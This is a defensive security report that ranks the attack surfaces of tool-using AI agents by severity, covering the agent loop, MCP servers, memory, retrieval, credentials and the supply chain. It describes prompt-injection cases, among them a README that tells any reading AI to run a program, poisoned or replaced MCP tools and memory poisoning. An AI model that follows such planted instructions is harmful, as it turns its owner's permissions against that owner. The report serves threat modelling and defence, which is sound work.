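# Ranking the attack surfaces of tool-using AI agents by the damage a compromise can do

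## How tool-using agents work, and what severity means

A tool-using AI agent is a software system in which a large language model reads outside information and acts on other systems through tools. The language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. A tool can be a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a mailbox, a web browser, a database or a cloud account. An attacker who misleads an ordinary chatbot usually causes a bad answer, but a misled agent can delete files or approve a payment because its owner has given it permission to do so.

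An attack surface is a place where an attacker can feed input to an agent or alter one of its parts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that each tool, data source and memory store gives attackers another way in. Some of these are far more valuable to an attacker than others, mostly because of how the agent works.

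### The agent cycle

The model itself only produces text. A second program, which developers call the harness, assembles the model's input, reads its output and operates the tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a popular Python project and set up a local copy. One cycle then runs as follows:

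1. The goal arrives. The harness puts it into a prompt, together with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. Software translates the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model continues the sequence with new tokens, and these may include a plan for the task.
3. The model's output is either a final answer or a request for a tool, here perhaps a web search.
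4. The harness runs the tool. At this step something outside the model can change.
5. The harness appends the tool's result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. Text from a web page the agent read early on normally stays in the prompt, so it can still affect a command many steps later.

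Most agents have other parts too. A retriever searches an index of documents for passages close in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. Long-term memory carries notes from one session into later ones. Many agents also connect to servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling external tools. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment, but Bolin states that it does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits. To use mail, payment or cloud services, an agent holds credentials, which are secret keys or tokens that prove its identity. A thief who copies them can act as the agent without access to the model. In a multi-agent system, agents pass tasks and results to one another, so an attacker who controls one can mislead the others.

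### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's user interface. In indirect injection, the attacker places it in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form as a mismatch of authority, in which outside content influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it.

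*SoK*, a survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), gives an example that fits the Python request above. An attacker edits a project's README, the introductory file that comes with most software, to tell any AI that reads it to download and run a certain program. The agent picks that project and reads the file, and the attacker's instruction enters the prompt along with everything else. If the model then requests the shell and no other component checks the command, the attacker's program runs on the user's machine, even though the user didn't ask for it and may never have seen the README.

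Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types commands in SQL, a database query language, into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

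Developers mark which parts of a prompt came from the system, the user or a tool, and train models to give these roles different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggests why. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. When they then marked text written by real users as tool output, the probes across four open models still put the probability that it was user text at 76 to 88%, which means the wording outweighed the label.

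The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file while it summarized a web page, keeping the malicious command fixed and varying only the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most.

Exactly how a model comes to act on an attacker's text is still an open question. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found that a probe of a model's internal state could tell instructions from data even when the content and format changed, but this signal alone did not show which internal edit would change the agent's next action. So a model may carry some record of where text came from and still act on the wrong text. A ranking by damage does not depend on the mechanism, because the harness receives the attacker's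 tool request either way.

Models have become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so these tests now reveal little weakness. But attackers have also changed their methods. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible stories, and filters that scan for malicious text usually miss them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

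### The confused deputy

This kind of failure had a name in computer security long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

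The compiler is the deputy, a program with its own authority that someone else tricks into using that authority for them. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both its own permission and the user's, and couldn't keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The compiler would write statistics with its own capability and debugging output with one that the user supplied. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

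David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Programmers could fix the compiler by telling it whose authority went with which file. A model gives them no reliable place to record that distinction, so the safeguard has to be outside the model. David C therefore recommends assuming that if a system calls tools based on a model's output, an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to those tools. David C also cites a design rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing somebody's information should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, an agent would have no access to the payment system while reading mail from strangers.

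Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical case with the same structure as Hardy's. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's ordinary work, which delays detection. The damage came from the agent's permissions, since the tool alone was worth very little to an attacker.

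### Surface, method, vulnerability and outcome

Discussions of agent security often run together four things that a ranking has to keep apart. The attack surface is where the attacker gets in, and the attack method is what the attacker does there. A vulnerability is the weakness that lets the method work. The outcome is what the attacker ends up with. The two cases above separate as follows:

| | README case | Procurement case |
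|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | A file in a public software project | A minor tool connected to the agent |
| Attack method | Indirect prompt injection | Takeover of the tool, then crafted requests |
| Vulnerability | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data, and nothing checks the shell command | The agent has far more access than its work needs |
| Outcome | The attacker's program runs on the user's machine | Altered contracts and unauthorized payments |

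Prompt injection belongs in the second row because it is a method. Attackers can use it through many surfaces, so it has no single severity level. In the README case, the same line of text might have caused an agent without a shell to produce nothing worse than a misleading summary.

Dehghantanha also distinguishes among the attacker's goals. Data theft, fraud and wasting computing resources are ends in themselves, while gaining extra privileges or planting something that survives into later sessions mostly serves to make other attacks possible. An exploit of the second kind may look harmless at first, so an estimate of its severity has to include the attacks it enables.

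### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is the damage done if an exploit succeeds. Likelihood is the chance that somebody tries the attack and succeeds. Risk combines the two, and its simplest measure is expected loss:

expected loss = likelihood × severity

Ranking attack surfaces by severity and by expected loss can give opposite orders. Suppose a firm's agent reads public web pages and also uses an MCP server that holds the keys to the firm's cloud account. The figures are invented and assume at most one incident of each kind a year.

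| Surface | Likelihood per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 20% | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| MCP server with cloud keys | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |

A compromise of the server is more than thirty times as severe as one through the web pages, but the web pages have the higher expected loss. The ranking by expected loss is fragile because it reverses if the server's yearly chance of compromise exceeds 0.6%, and hardly any firm could estimate that chance to within a tenth of a percentage point.

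The measured likelihood of a successful attack varies greatly even when the agent and its permissions stay the same. VentureBeat reported figures from a document that Anthropic published in February 2026 about its then latest models. Against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. A defender can't reliably extrapolate from the single-attempt figure. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten tries. The actual rate was lower even after 200, which suggests that attacks succeeded early in some test cases and hardly ever in others.

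Later defenses lowered attack success rates, but persistent attackers still did better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes agents that researchers had trained to resist injection. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded on average in fewer than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks as known weak spots, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they show how much the likelihood of a successful attack depends on who is attacking and for how long.

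This report therefore ranks attack surfaces by severity alone, meaning how much damage can follow one successful exploit through a surface. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that an injected instruction can be present in the input without the model following it, and that the attack succeeds only if the model follows it. Formal scoring systems put numbers on severity, but a defender can begin with David C's worst-case rule. The rule will overstate the damage in many real incidents, since an attacker may not find or want everything within reach.

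A severity ranking helps defenders decide what an agent should have permission to do, which they can control, unlike an attacker's skill and patience. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so a separate system caps the refunds. OpenAI also describes an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Defenders can use a severity ranking to choose which combinations of source and sink to break up first. They can't use it to plan a whole security budget, because it would put a catastrophic but nearly impossible attack above a less severe one that happens every month.

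Such limits need checking against what an attacker could do within them. In a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security described injection attacks in which an allow-list, a list of commands the agent may run without asking, helped the attacker because it already contained every command the attack needed.

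## Listing every attack surface of an agent

A ranking can cover only the attack surfaces that somebody has listed. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a volunteer body that publishes widely used lists of security risks, treats the lack of an inventory as a risk in itself. Without a central list of its agents' tools and permissions, a company can't enforce limits on them or judge how exposed it is.

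### The method

Security engineers can build such a list in four steps:

1. Draw the data flows, with an arrow for every path by which information enters the agent, moves through it and leaves for other systems.
2. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust.
3. List every input, store, tool, credential, software dependency and peer agent.
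4. For each item, record who can write to it or alter it, and what must already be true before an attacker can use it.

The agent cycle is a good first draft of the diagram, but it needs more detail about the moment the agent acts. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which presents a program that removes unneeded private data from tool calls, divides an agent's work into five stages: receiving the user's input, reasoning, writing a tool's arguments (details such as a file name or a search term), running the tool, and delegating to another agent. Drawing the third and fourth stages separately shows that a check can go between them, after the model has made its choice but before anything outside the agent has changed.

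The standard symbols for these diagrams don't suit agents well. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that one agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. Drawing the model, the harness, the memory and each tool as separate boxes avoids most of this difficulty.

Once the diagram exists, an engineer can follow an attacker's text through it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* recommends mapping an agent's workflows to find the weak points. *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, a summary of that guidance by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, says taint tracing, which tracks how untrusted data moves through a system, can complement the mapping. In the README attack, for example, the attacker's sentence crosses one boundary when it enters the prompt and another when the model's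 output reaches the shell. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), a paper on automating this analysis, cautions that a path on the diagram isn't enough to tell whether there is a security problem. The engineer also has to know where the data came from, what checks it passes through, what privileges the final action has and what that action changes outside the agent.

How much trust a boundary deserves depends on who the attacker might be. *ToolMinimize* treats the link between user and agent as trusted because the user chose to use the agent. It treats the link between agent and tool as semi-trusted because the agent's operator picked the tool, but another company may run it under its own data policies. It treats trust between agents as variable because the user agreed only to the first agent's practices. These labels suit a study of privacy, where the user is the person to protect, but they would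 be wrong for a customer service agent on a public website, where anybody can be the user and some users will try direct injection.

Some boundaries that an engineer would expect don't exist. WebMCP is a protocol that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. Browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the site's address. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) points out that a site's own code shares one origin with the advertising and analytics scripts that the site loads from other companies. All of them can register tools for the agent. An inventory with a single entry for "the website" would therefore combine what may be a dozen separate sources of tools.

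*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that each tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level. An engineer can fill in the first four for each entry in the third step and leave the risk level blank until the ranking.

Indirect writers are the easiest thing to overlook in the fourth step. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a typical memory store with two writers: the host program, which saves what the user asks it to save, and the agent, which saves observations it judges worth keeping. A stranger can't write to this store directly, but if the agent reads the stranger's email and saves a note about it, the stranger has in effect written to memory.

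### Five kinds of attacker

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey is a good checklist for this fourth step, because it sorts attackers by the access they start with. An external attacker has no special access and types prompts or sends links as an ordinary user would. A malicious content provider controls something the agent may read, such as a web page, a PDF or the responses of an outside service, and need not be a user of the agent. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component before it reaches the agent, for instance by publishing a plugin that works normally until a certain prompt triggers it. Insiders and developers can already change the agent's configuration, prompts, secrets or documents. The last type of attacker has taken over a service the agent relies on, such as its email provider, and can send the agent instructions through a channel that looks legitimate.

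For each item in the inventory, an engineer can ask which of the five classes could write to it. One person may belong to several. Someone who emails a company's shared mailbox has only an outsider's access, but becomes a content provider when the agent reads the message on an employee's behalf. The survey focuses on insiders' mistakes and mostly leaves out deliberate sabotage, so a company worried about malicious staff would have to extend it.

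The survey also separates the parts of an agent that have to be sound from the parts that defenders should assume are hostile. The first group is the trusted computing base, an older term in computer security for the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put four things in it:

- the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions
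- the machinery that runs tools and enforces their limits, including sandboxes
- the storage and issuing of credentials
- the software that indexes the company's own documents, together with the stores that hold them

User input, outside content, tool outputs and the model's own output lie outside the base. The model's output is excluded because even a model that hasn't been tampered with may repeat an attacker's command, so the survey treats the model as an "untrusted code generator". The model's weights are part of the base, since an attacker who altered them could affect everything the agent does.

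The document index is part of the base, but every employee who can edit an internal page can change what goes into it. Hundreds of people may therefore be able to write to a component the whole system depends on. Long-term memory is in neither group. Outsiders can easily write to it through the agent, so it is safer to treat it as hostile.

### Eight surfaces

The survey then lists eight attack surfaces. For each one, it gives the usual precondition for using it and the place where a compromise can persist beyond the session in which it began.

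| Surface | What an attacker usually needs | Where the compromise can persist |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and content | A way to give the agent input, or content that it can reach | Only in the session |
| Index building | The ability to change the document collection | The index |
| Retrieval | Unvetted sources or weak access rules | Not applicable |
| Tools | A tool with loose rules for its input | The workspace |
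| Cloud interfaces | A token with more access than the work requires | The token |
| Memory | Memory that outside text can get into | The memory store |
| Multi-agent messaging | An open message channel or weak authentication | The network of agents |
| Supply chain | The agent's trust in a dependency or plugin | The update channel |

The prompt is the easiest surface to reach, because an attacker needs only a chat window or a page that the agent will visit. The survey treats the compromise as ending with the session, which is right for the prompt itself but can understate the problem for content the agent reads. A malicious email stays in the mailbox, and the attack starts again when the agent reads it in a later session.

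Attackers can target document search at two stages, index building and retrieval. To build an index, software typically splits documents into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker who plants or edits a document before this happens may wait weeks for somebody to ask a matching question. Changing a public wiki takes no special access, while changing a closed collection may require an insider. Attacks on retrieval happen when somebody asks a question. The attacker may manipulate the search to favor a particular document. The search may also ignore access rules and return a file that the user has no right to see, a leak that requires no malicious text.

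Attackers generally reach tools through the arguments the model writes, so they usually need to influence the model first, often through prompt injection. If a file tool accepts any path, they can then get the model to request a file outside the project folder. Files the tool writes to the agent's workspace can remain after the session and influence a later one.

Cloud interfaces depend on tokens. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that authorization is optional in MCP and that the specification does not require tokens to expire or operators to replace them regularly. The guidance also describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that asked users for blanket access, which malicious tools could use to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes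 it, and cloud jobs the attacker has started may keep running afterwards at the victim's expense.

An attack through memory works only if the agent has first read the attacker's text and saved it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of asking an agent to save to memory a summary of material that contains instructions. The agent can recall the entry in any later session until somebody finds and deletes it.

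In a multi-agent system, an attacker can forge messages or register a fake agent if the channel doesn't verify senders. Cleaning the first compromised agent may not be enough, because others may have already read the same text. The supply chain covers model weights, datasets, plugins and software packages. An attack through it only requires the company to install a compromised component. If the compromise is in the update channel, reinstalling the software can bring it back.

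The survey lists seven surfaces in its text headings, eight in its table, which splits document search in two, and ten in its architecture diagram. There is probably no correct total. For a ranking, the practical rule is to split an entry only when its parts have different writers or different preconditions.

### Why tools need more than one entry

By that rule, the survey's single entry for tools is too coarse. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server first registers its tools by sending a list with each tool's name, description and input format. The harness normally adds this list to the prompt, and a tool returns output only after the agent calls it. An attacker can therefore use a tool's registration, its description or its results.

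Tool descriptions reach the model before tool outputs do. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that a poisoned description enters the prompt at registration, so it influences the model before any tool is called. The paper also notes that injections written for tool outputs mostly fail when moved into descriptions. Attackers need different text for the two surfaces, and resisting one kind of attack doesn't show that an agent can resist the other.

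A malicious tool description can make an agent misuse a tool from another server. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious one. The malicious server's descriptions led the agent to expose messages from the trusted server. The malicious server had presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use, so approval at installation offered no protection. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often change what it does without asking them again.

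People may not notice the malicious text even if they look. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, has a separate entry for description poisoning and lists tricks such as invisible characters that the model reads but a reviewer doesn't see. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found security information in only 7% of their descriptions. It also found that 13 of 53 known vulnerabilities took effect at registration and the other 40 when an agent called the tool, so a tester who examined only tool calls could have missed about a quarter of them.

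Even a yes-or-no field can be an attack surface. MCP servers can attach a hint that a tool only reads data. According to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these hints may be false, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a malicious tool to web pages and varied its metadata. None of the three models called the tool when its description was neutral, but they called it in 87% of runs on average when the researchers changed only the read-only hint.

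Lee and colleagues also show why registration deserves its own entry. Their attacker controls a script that the victim's website loads from another company. In one attack, the script registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one was registered. All three models called the fake tool every time, but they finished the user's task in only 17% of runs, so a user would probably have noticed a problem. In another attack, the script kept the real tools and added one whose description presented it as a required step. This attack worked in 59% of runs, and the models completed 81% of tasks, which makes it much harder to spot.

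The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may judge descriptions better. That would help less against a replaced tool, because the false list is in place before the model starts to reason. The harness has to check which server or script a tool name came from. The NSA reports that many MCP clients can't do this reliably, so a tool from a public registry may run in place of a local tool with the same name.

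A malicious tool may not need to deceive the model with text. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes tools whose interfaces look legitimate but whose code is hostile. When the model reasonably chooses such a tool, the call runs the attacker's code. A filter that searches tool descriptions for suspicious instructions would not detect these tools.

Tool outputs are also an attack surface, even when they are images. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) includes attacks that hide instructions in an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned document. Software extracts the words from the image, and they end up in the arguments of another tool. More people can write text that appears in a tool's output than in its description, because the server's operator writes the description, while the output may contain text from anyone whose data the server returns.

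### Other ways to divide an agent

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, presents MAESTRO, a framework that divides the system by architecture instead of by point of entry. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, which includes marketplaces and registries. An engineer lists the threats within each layer, then those that cross layers, before assessing likelihood and impact.

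Huang includes the monitoring software, which an attacker could alter to hide an intrusion, the container images, which are the packaged software from which a company launches its agents, and the registry where agents find one another. None of these has a row among the eight surfaces, and for a company with a large deployment these are serious omissions.

MAESTRO is less suitable for a ranking because it counts some things twice. Manipulated training data appears under both foundation models and data operations. *Templates*, part of Agentic Threat Modeling's community guide to using MAESTRO, places an MCP server in the framework layer for its tool definitions and in the infrastructure layer for the machine it runs on. When OWASP matched its ten main agent risks to MAESTRO's seven layers, four appeared in two layers each. OWASP presents the match as a guide to where risks concentrate, and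 the overlap is harmless for finding threats, since two people looking at the same server may notice different problems. In a ranking, though, the server would appear twice, and neither position would reflect the full damage a compromise could do.

Huang's layers also mix points of entry with outcomes. The lists include bias and regulatory non-compliance, neither of which is a place where an attacker gets in. Prompt injection is missing from all seven lists, and Huang mentions it only in a later passage about conversational agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for open peer review in June, expands the framework to ten layers. According to the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), these form three groups: infrastructure and knowledge, action and execution, and governance. Several of the new layers span all the others, so a component can still belong to more than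 one layer.

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach, testing agents that order food, help in shops and book travel. It defines an attack surface as an "execution-level interface" through which an adversary with a given level of access can influence the agent. At the lowest level, the attacker can use only the inputs that the agent exposes to outsiders. At the next level, the attacker can change internal state such as memory or tool results, and at the highest, the system's own instructions. Combining these levels with four components of an agent gives five surfaces: user instructions, the external environment, memory, tool feedback and the agent's codebase.

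The definition usefully attaches a precondition to every surface. In one of their examples, an attacker alters a product's details in a delivery app, and the agent orders the product for a user who is allergic to it. This attack goes through the environment and requires no access to the agent's internals.

But the definition leaves out attacks that happen before or apart from the agent's run, such as a poisoned software package that takes effect at installation or the theft of a cloud token. There is also no separate surface for messages from other agents. Internal documents are hard to place, too. Zheng and colleagues include outside knowledge in their memory component but define the memory surface as tampering with the agent's historical records. A tester could file a poisoned company document under memory, tool feedback or the environment.

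*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on a user's own devices. One of the seven components it identifies is a gateway that checks identities, keeps sessions open and routes messages from chat apps. None of the eight surfaces covers this gateway. OpenClaw also has skills, add-ons that combine a description, written instructions and supporting files such as scripts. An attacker can therefore use a skill's text or its code, and an inventory has to record both. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies risks by whether the agent is communicating with a user, another agent or the environment. That works well for messages, but a poisoned note in the agent's own memory has no obvious place, because the memory isn't a communication partner.

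The eight surfaces are the best starting point for a ranking by damage, because most of them correspond to something with identifiable writers. However, the list should have separate entries for tool registration, tool descriptions and tool outputs, and it should include the gateway and the monitoring system.

### An example assistant

Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant that reads a shared mailbox and the web, searches internal documents, and runs shell commands in a code repository. It has a token for the company's cloud account, keeps long-term memory, and uses MCP servers that other companies run. Each of these abilities is common.

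The assistant's data flows follow the agent cycle. An employee's request reaches the harness through a gateway, and the harness adds any relevant memories to the prompt. The model may then request mail, a web page, a document search, a shell command, a cloud action or an MCP tool. At the end of a task, the assistant may save a note to memory.

Outside text enters through the mailbox, the web and the MCP servers. It can also enter through the repository if the company accepts outside contributions or uses third-party packages. Commands leave through the shell, the cloud interface and the MCP servers. These entry and exit points are the main trust boundaries. Another boundary separates the people who may edit internal documents from those who may read them, since a search that ignores the difference could leak files between departments.

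Tracing one email through the diagram shows an easily missed boundary, where outside text enters the assistant's memory. A stranger writes to the shared mailbox, and the assistant reads the message and saves a note that a supplier has new bank details. In a later session, the harness loads the note as the assistant's own memory. Unless the store records where each entry came from, nothing in the prompt shows that the claim came from a stranger. The inventory should therefore list the stranger as a possible writer to memory.

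The assistant has no peer agents, but the peer-agent entry still belongs in the inventory because one of the MCP servers may run its own agent behind its interface. The company wouldn't know unless it asked the operator.

The inventory below follows the path of data through the assistant, and its order implies nothing about damage.

| Surface | Who can write to it or alter it | What must already be true | How long a compromise can last |
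|---|---|---|---|
| Employee requests | Employees, or anyone who takes over an employee's account | The person has a working login | The session |
| Gateway | Its administrators and developers | The attacker has an administrator's access or finds a flaw in the login check | Until the company closes the gap |
| System prompt and harness | Developers and administrators | The attacker has permission to change them | Until somebody restores a clean version |
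| Shared mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant reads the message | The session, and again at each rereading |
| Web pages | Site owners, people who post there, and companies whose scripts the site loads | The assistant opens the page | The session, and again at each visit |
| Document index | Employees who can edit documents, and the index's administrators | The index has taken in the changed document | Until somebody corrects the document and updates the index |
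| Document search | Administrators of its access rules, and anyone who can add documents that compete in the results | The search ignores a reader's rights or favors a planted document | One search, unless the cause remains |
| Code repository | Developers, and outsiders whose changes they accept | The assistant reads a changed file or runs a changed script | Until somebody reverses the change |
| Shell | The model, under the influence of any text in its prompt | The harness runs the command without an effective check | As long as the files or programs it leaves behind |
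| Cloud token | Administrators set its access, and anyone who copies it can use it | The token is valid, and the attacker can copy it or steer the assistant's cloud requests | Until it expires or somebody revokes it, and longer for jobs already running |
| Long-term memory | The harness, the assistant and, indirectly, anyone whose text the assistant reads | The assistant saves the attacker's text or a note drawn from it | Until somebody deletes the entry |
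| MCP tool registration | The server's operator, or anyone who takes over the server | The harness accepts new or replaced tools without fresh approval | Until the company removes the tool or disconnects the server |
| MCP tool descriptions | The server's operator, or anyone who takes over the server | The harness puts the description into the prompt | Until somebody corrects the description or disconnects the server |
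| MCP tool outputs | The operator, and anyone whose data the server returns | The assistant calls the tool | The session, unless the assistant saves the output |
| Packages, plugins and the model | Their publishers, and anyone who takes over a publisher's account | The company installs a bad version or update | Until the company removes it and stops the bad updates |
| Logs and monitoring | Administrators, and any program that can write to the logs | The attacker can change the records or the monitoring software | Until somebody restores trustworthy monitoring |
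| Peer agents | Nobody directly, but possibly agents behind the MCP servers | An MCP server passes on another agent's messages | Unknown until the company asks the operators |

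## What one successful exploit can reach

The inventory of the example assistant shows who can write to each surface, but ranking the surfaces also requires knowing how much damage a compromise of each one can do. Security researchers were weighing damage against access long before anyone connected language models to tools.

### Damage divided by effort

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, proposed a metric for comparing similar programs, such as two mail servers. A journal article followed, Manadhata and Wing's *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). The metric covers three kinds of resource that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out: methods (pieces of the program's code), channels such as network connections, and stored data such as files. Each resource contributes

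damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access the attacker must acquire first, such as a login. The analyst assigns numbers to both, divides damage potential by effort, and adds up the ratios for each kind of resource.

All the code in the Cyrus mail server ran under one account that could read every user's mail. The researchers gave that privilege a value of 4 and counted the points where the code receives or sends data.

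| Who can use these points | Number of points | Damage ÷ effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before logging in | 40 | 4 ÷ 1 | 160 |
| Anonymous users | 35 | 4 ÷ 1 | 140 |
| Logged-in users | 35 | 4 ÷ 3 | 46.7 |
| Administrators | 37 | 4 ÷ 4 | 37 |

The total is about 384. The rival Courier server has a worse printed score, 522, although the terms listed for it add up to only about 474.

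The ratio mixes severity with part of likelihood, so a severity ranking uses only the numerator, which scores the method's privilege. The denominator scores the access needed to call it. In a comparison of two file-transfer servers, a method with full administrator privilege that only the administrator could call scored 5 ÷ 5 = 1. A method with an ordinary user's privilege that anonymous visitors could call scored 3 ÷ 1 = 3. The second method scored higher because it is easier to attack, even though the first can do more damage.

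The totals also depend on the numbers the analyst assigns to privilege and access levels. Manadhata and colleagues kept the order of the levels fixed and changed only the gaps between them. With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, the ProFTPD server scored 350 and Wu-FTPD 445. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785 and Wu-FTPD 1,672, which reversed their risk ranking.

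Their definition of an indirect entry point, a method that receives outside data through another method, fits agents well. In an ordinary program, an engineer has to trace which methods pass data to which, but in an agent the prompt connects them all. The mail reader puts a stranger's text into the prompt, and the model may then write a command based on it into the arguments of any tool. Every tool the model can call is therefore an indirect entry point for every stranger whose text the agent reads.

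### Attackers' goals and paths

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven goals that attackers may have. They divide these into outcomes, which are ends in themselves, and enablers, which mainly prepare further attacks.

| Goal | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Getting the agent to reveal internal documents or keys | Outcome |
| Subversion of integrity | Biasing the agent's choice of tools | Either |
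| Privilege escalation | Turning a typed message into a command on the host machine | Enabler |
| Resource abuse | Running up the owner's bill with repeated calls | Outcome |
| Fraud | Starting an unauthorized payment | Outcome |
| Persistence | Planting instructions in long-term memory | Enabler |
| Supply-chain compromise | Tampering with a plugin before anyone installs it | Enabler |

Their survey also matches these goals to attack surfaces. For the supply chain it lists only persistence and supply-chain compromise, both enablers. A ranking that counted only direct outcomes would therefore put a hostile plugin at the bottom, even though the plugin may run for months with the agent's own rights. The analyst has to follow each attack to its end, and the survey describes five common paths:

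- A user's own prompt leads the model to misuse a tool.
- Outside content, such as the README in the earlier example, leads the model to misuse a tool. The agent may read the content hours or days before anything happens.
- The attacker uses one tool to prepare an attack through another. A message sent with a chat tool might trick a colleague into revealing a password, which the agent then uses with a cloud tool.
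- A poisoned document enters the index and waits for a matching question. The usual result is a false answer or a leak, but instructions in the document can also lead to a privileged action, meaning one that the agent can take and the attacker can't.
- A compromised agent passes malicious instructions or forged messages to other agents.

When an attack moves from tool to tool, each step may look harmless by itself. An analyst who considers only the first tool the attacker reaches will underestimate the damage.

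### Counting the steps to a privileged action

The survey measures how far an attacker is from such an action with a quantity called Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED). The analyst draws the agent as a graph, with an arrow wherever one stage can influence another. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, then

PED = min { dist(u, π) : u ∈ U, π ∈ Π }

where dist(u, π) is the number of arrows on the shortest path from u to π. Suppose an office agent reads email, can add entries to a calendar, and can make bank transfers that pass an automatic policy check and get a person's approval. Its graph has two branches:

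- email → prompt → model output → calendar entry
- email → prompt → model output → policy check → human approval → bank transfer

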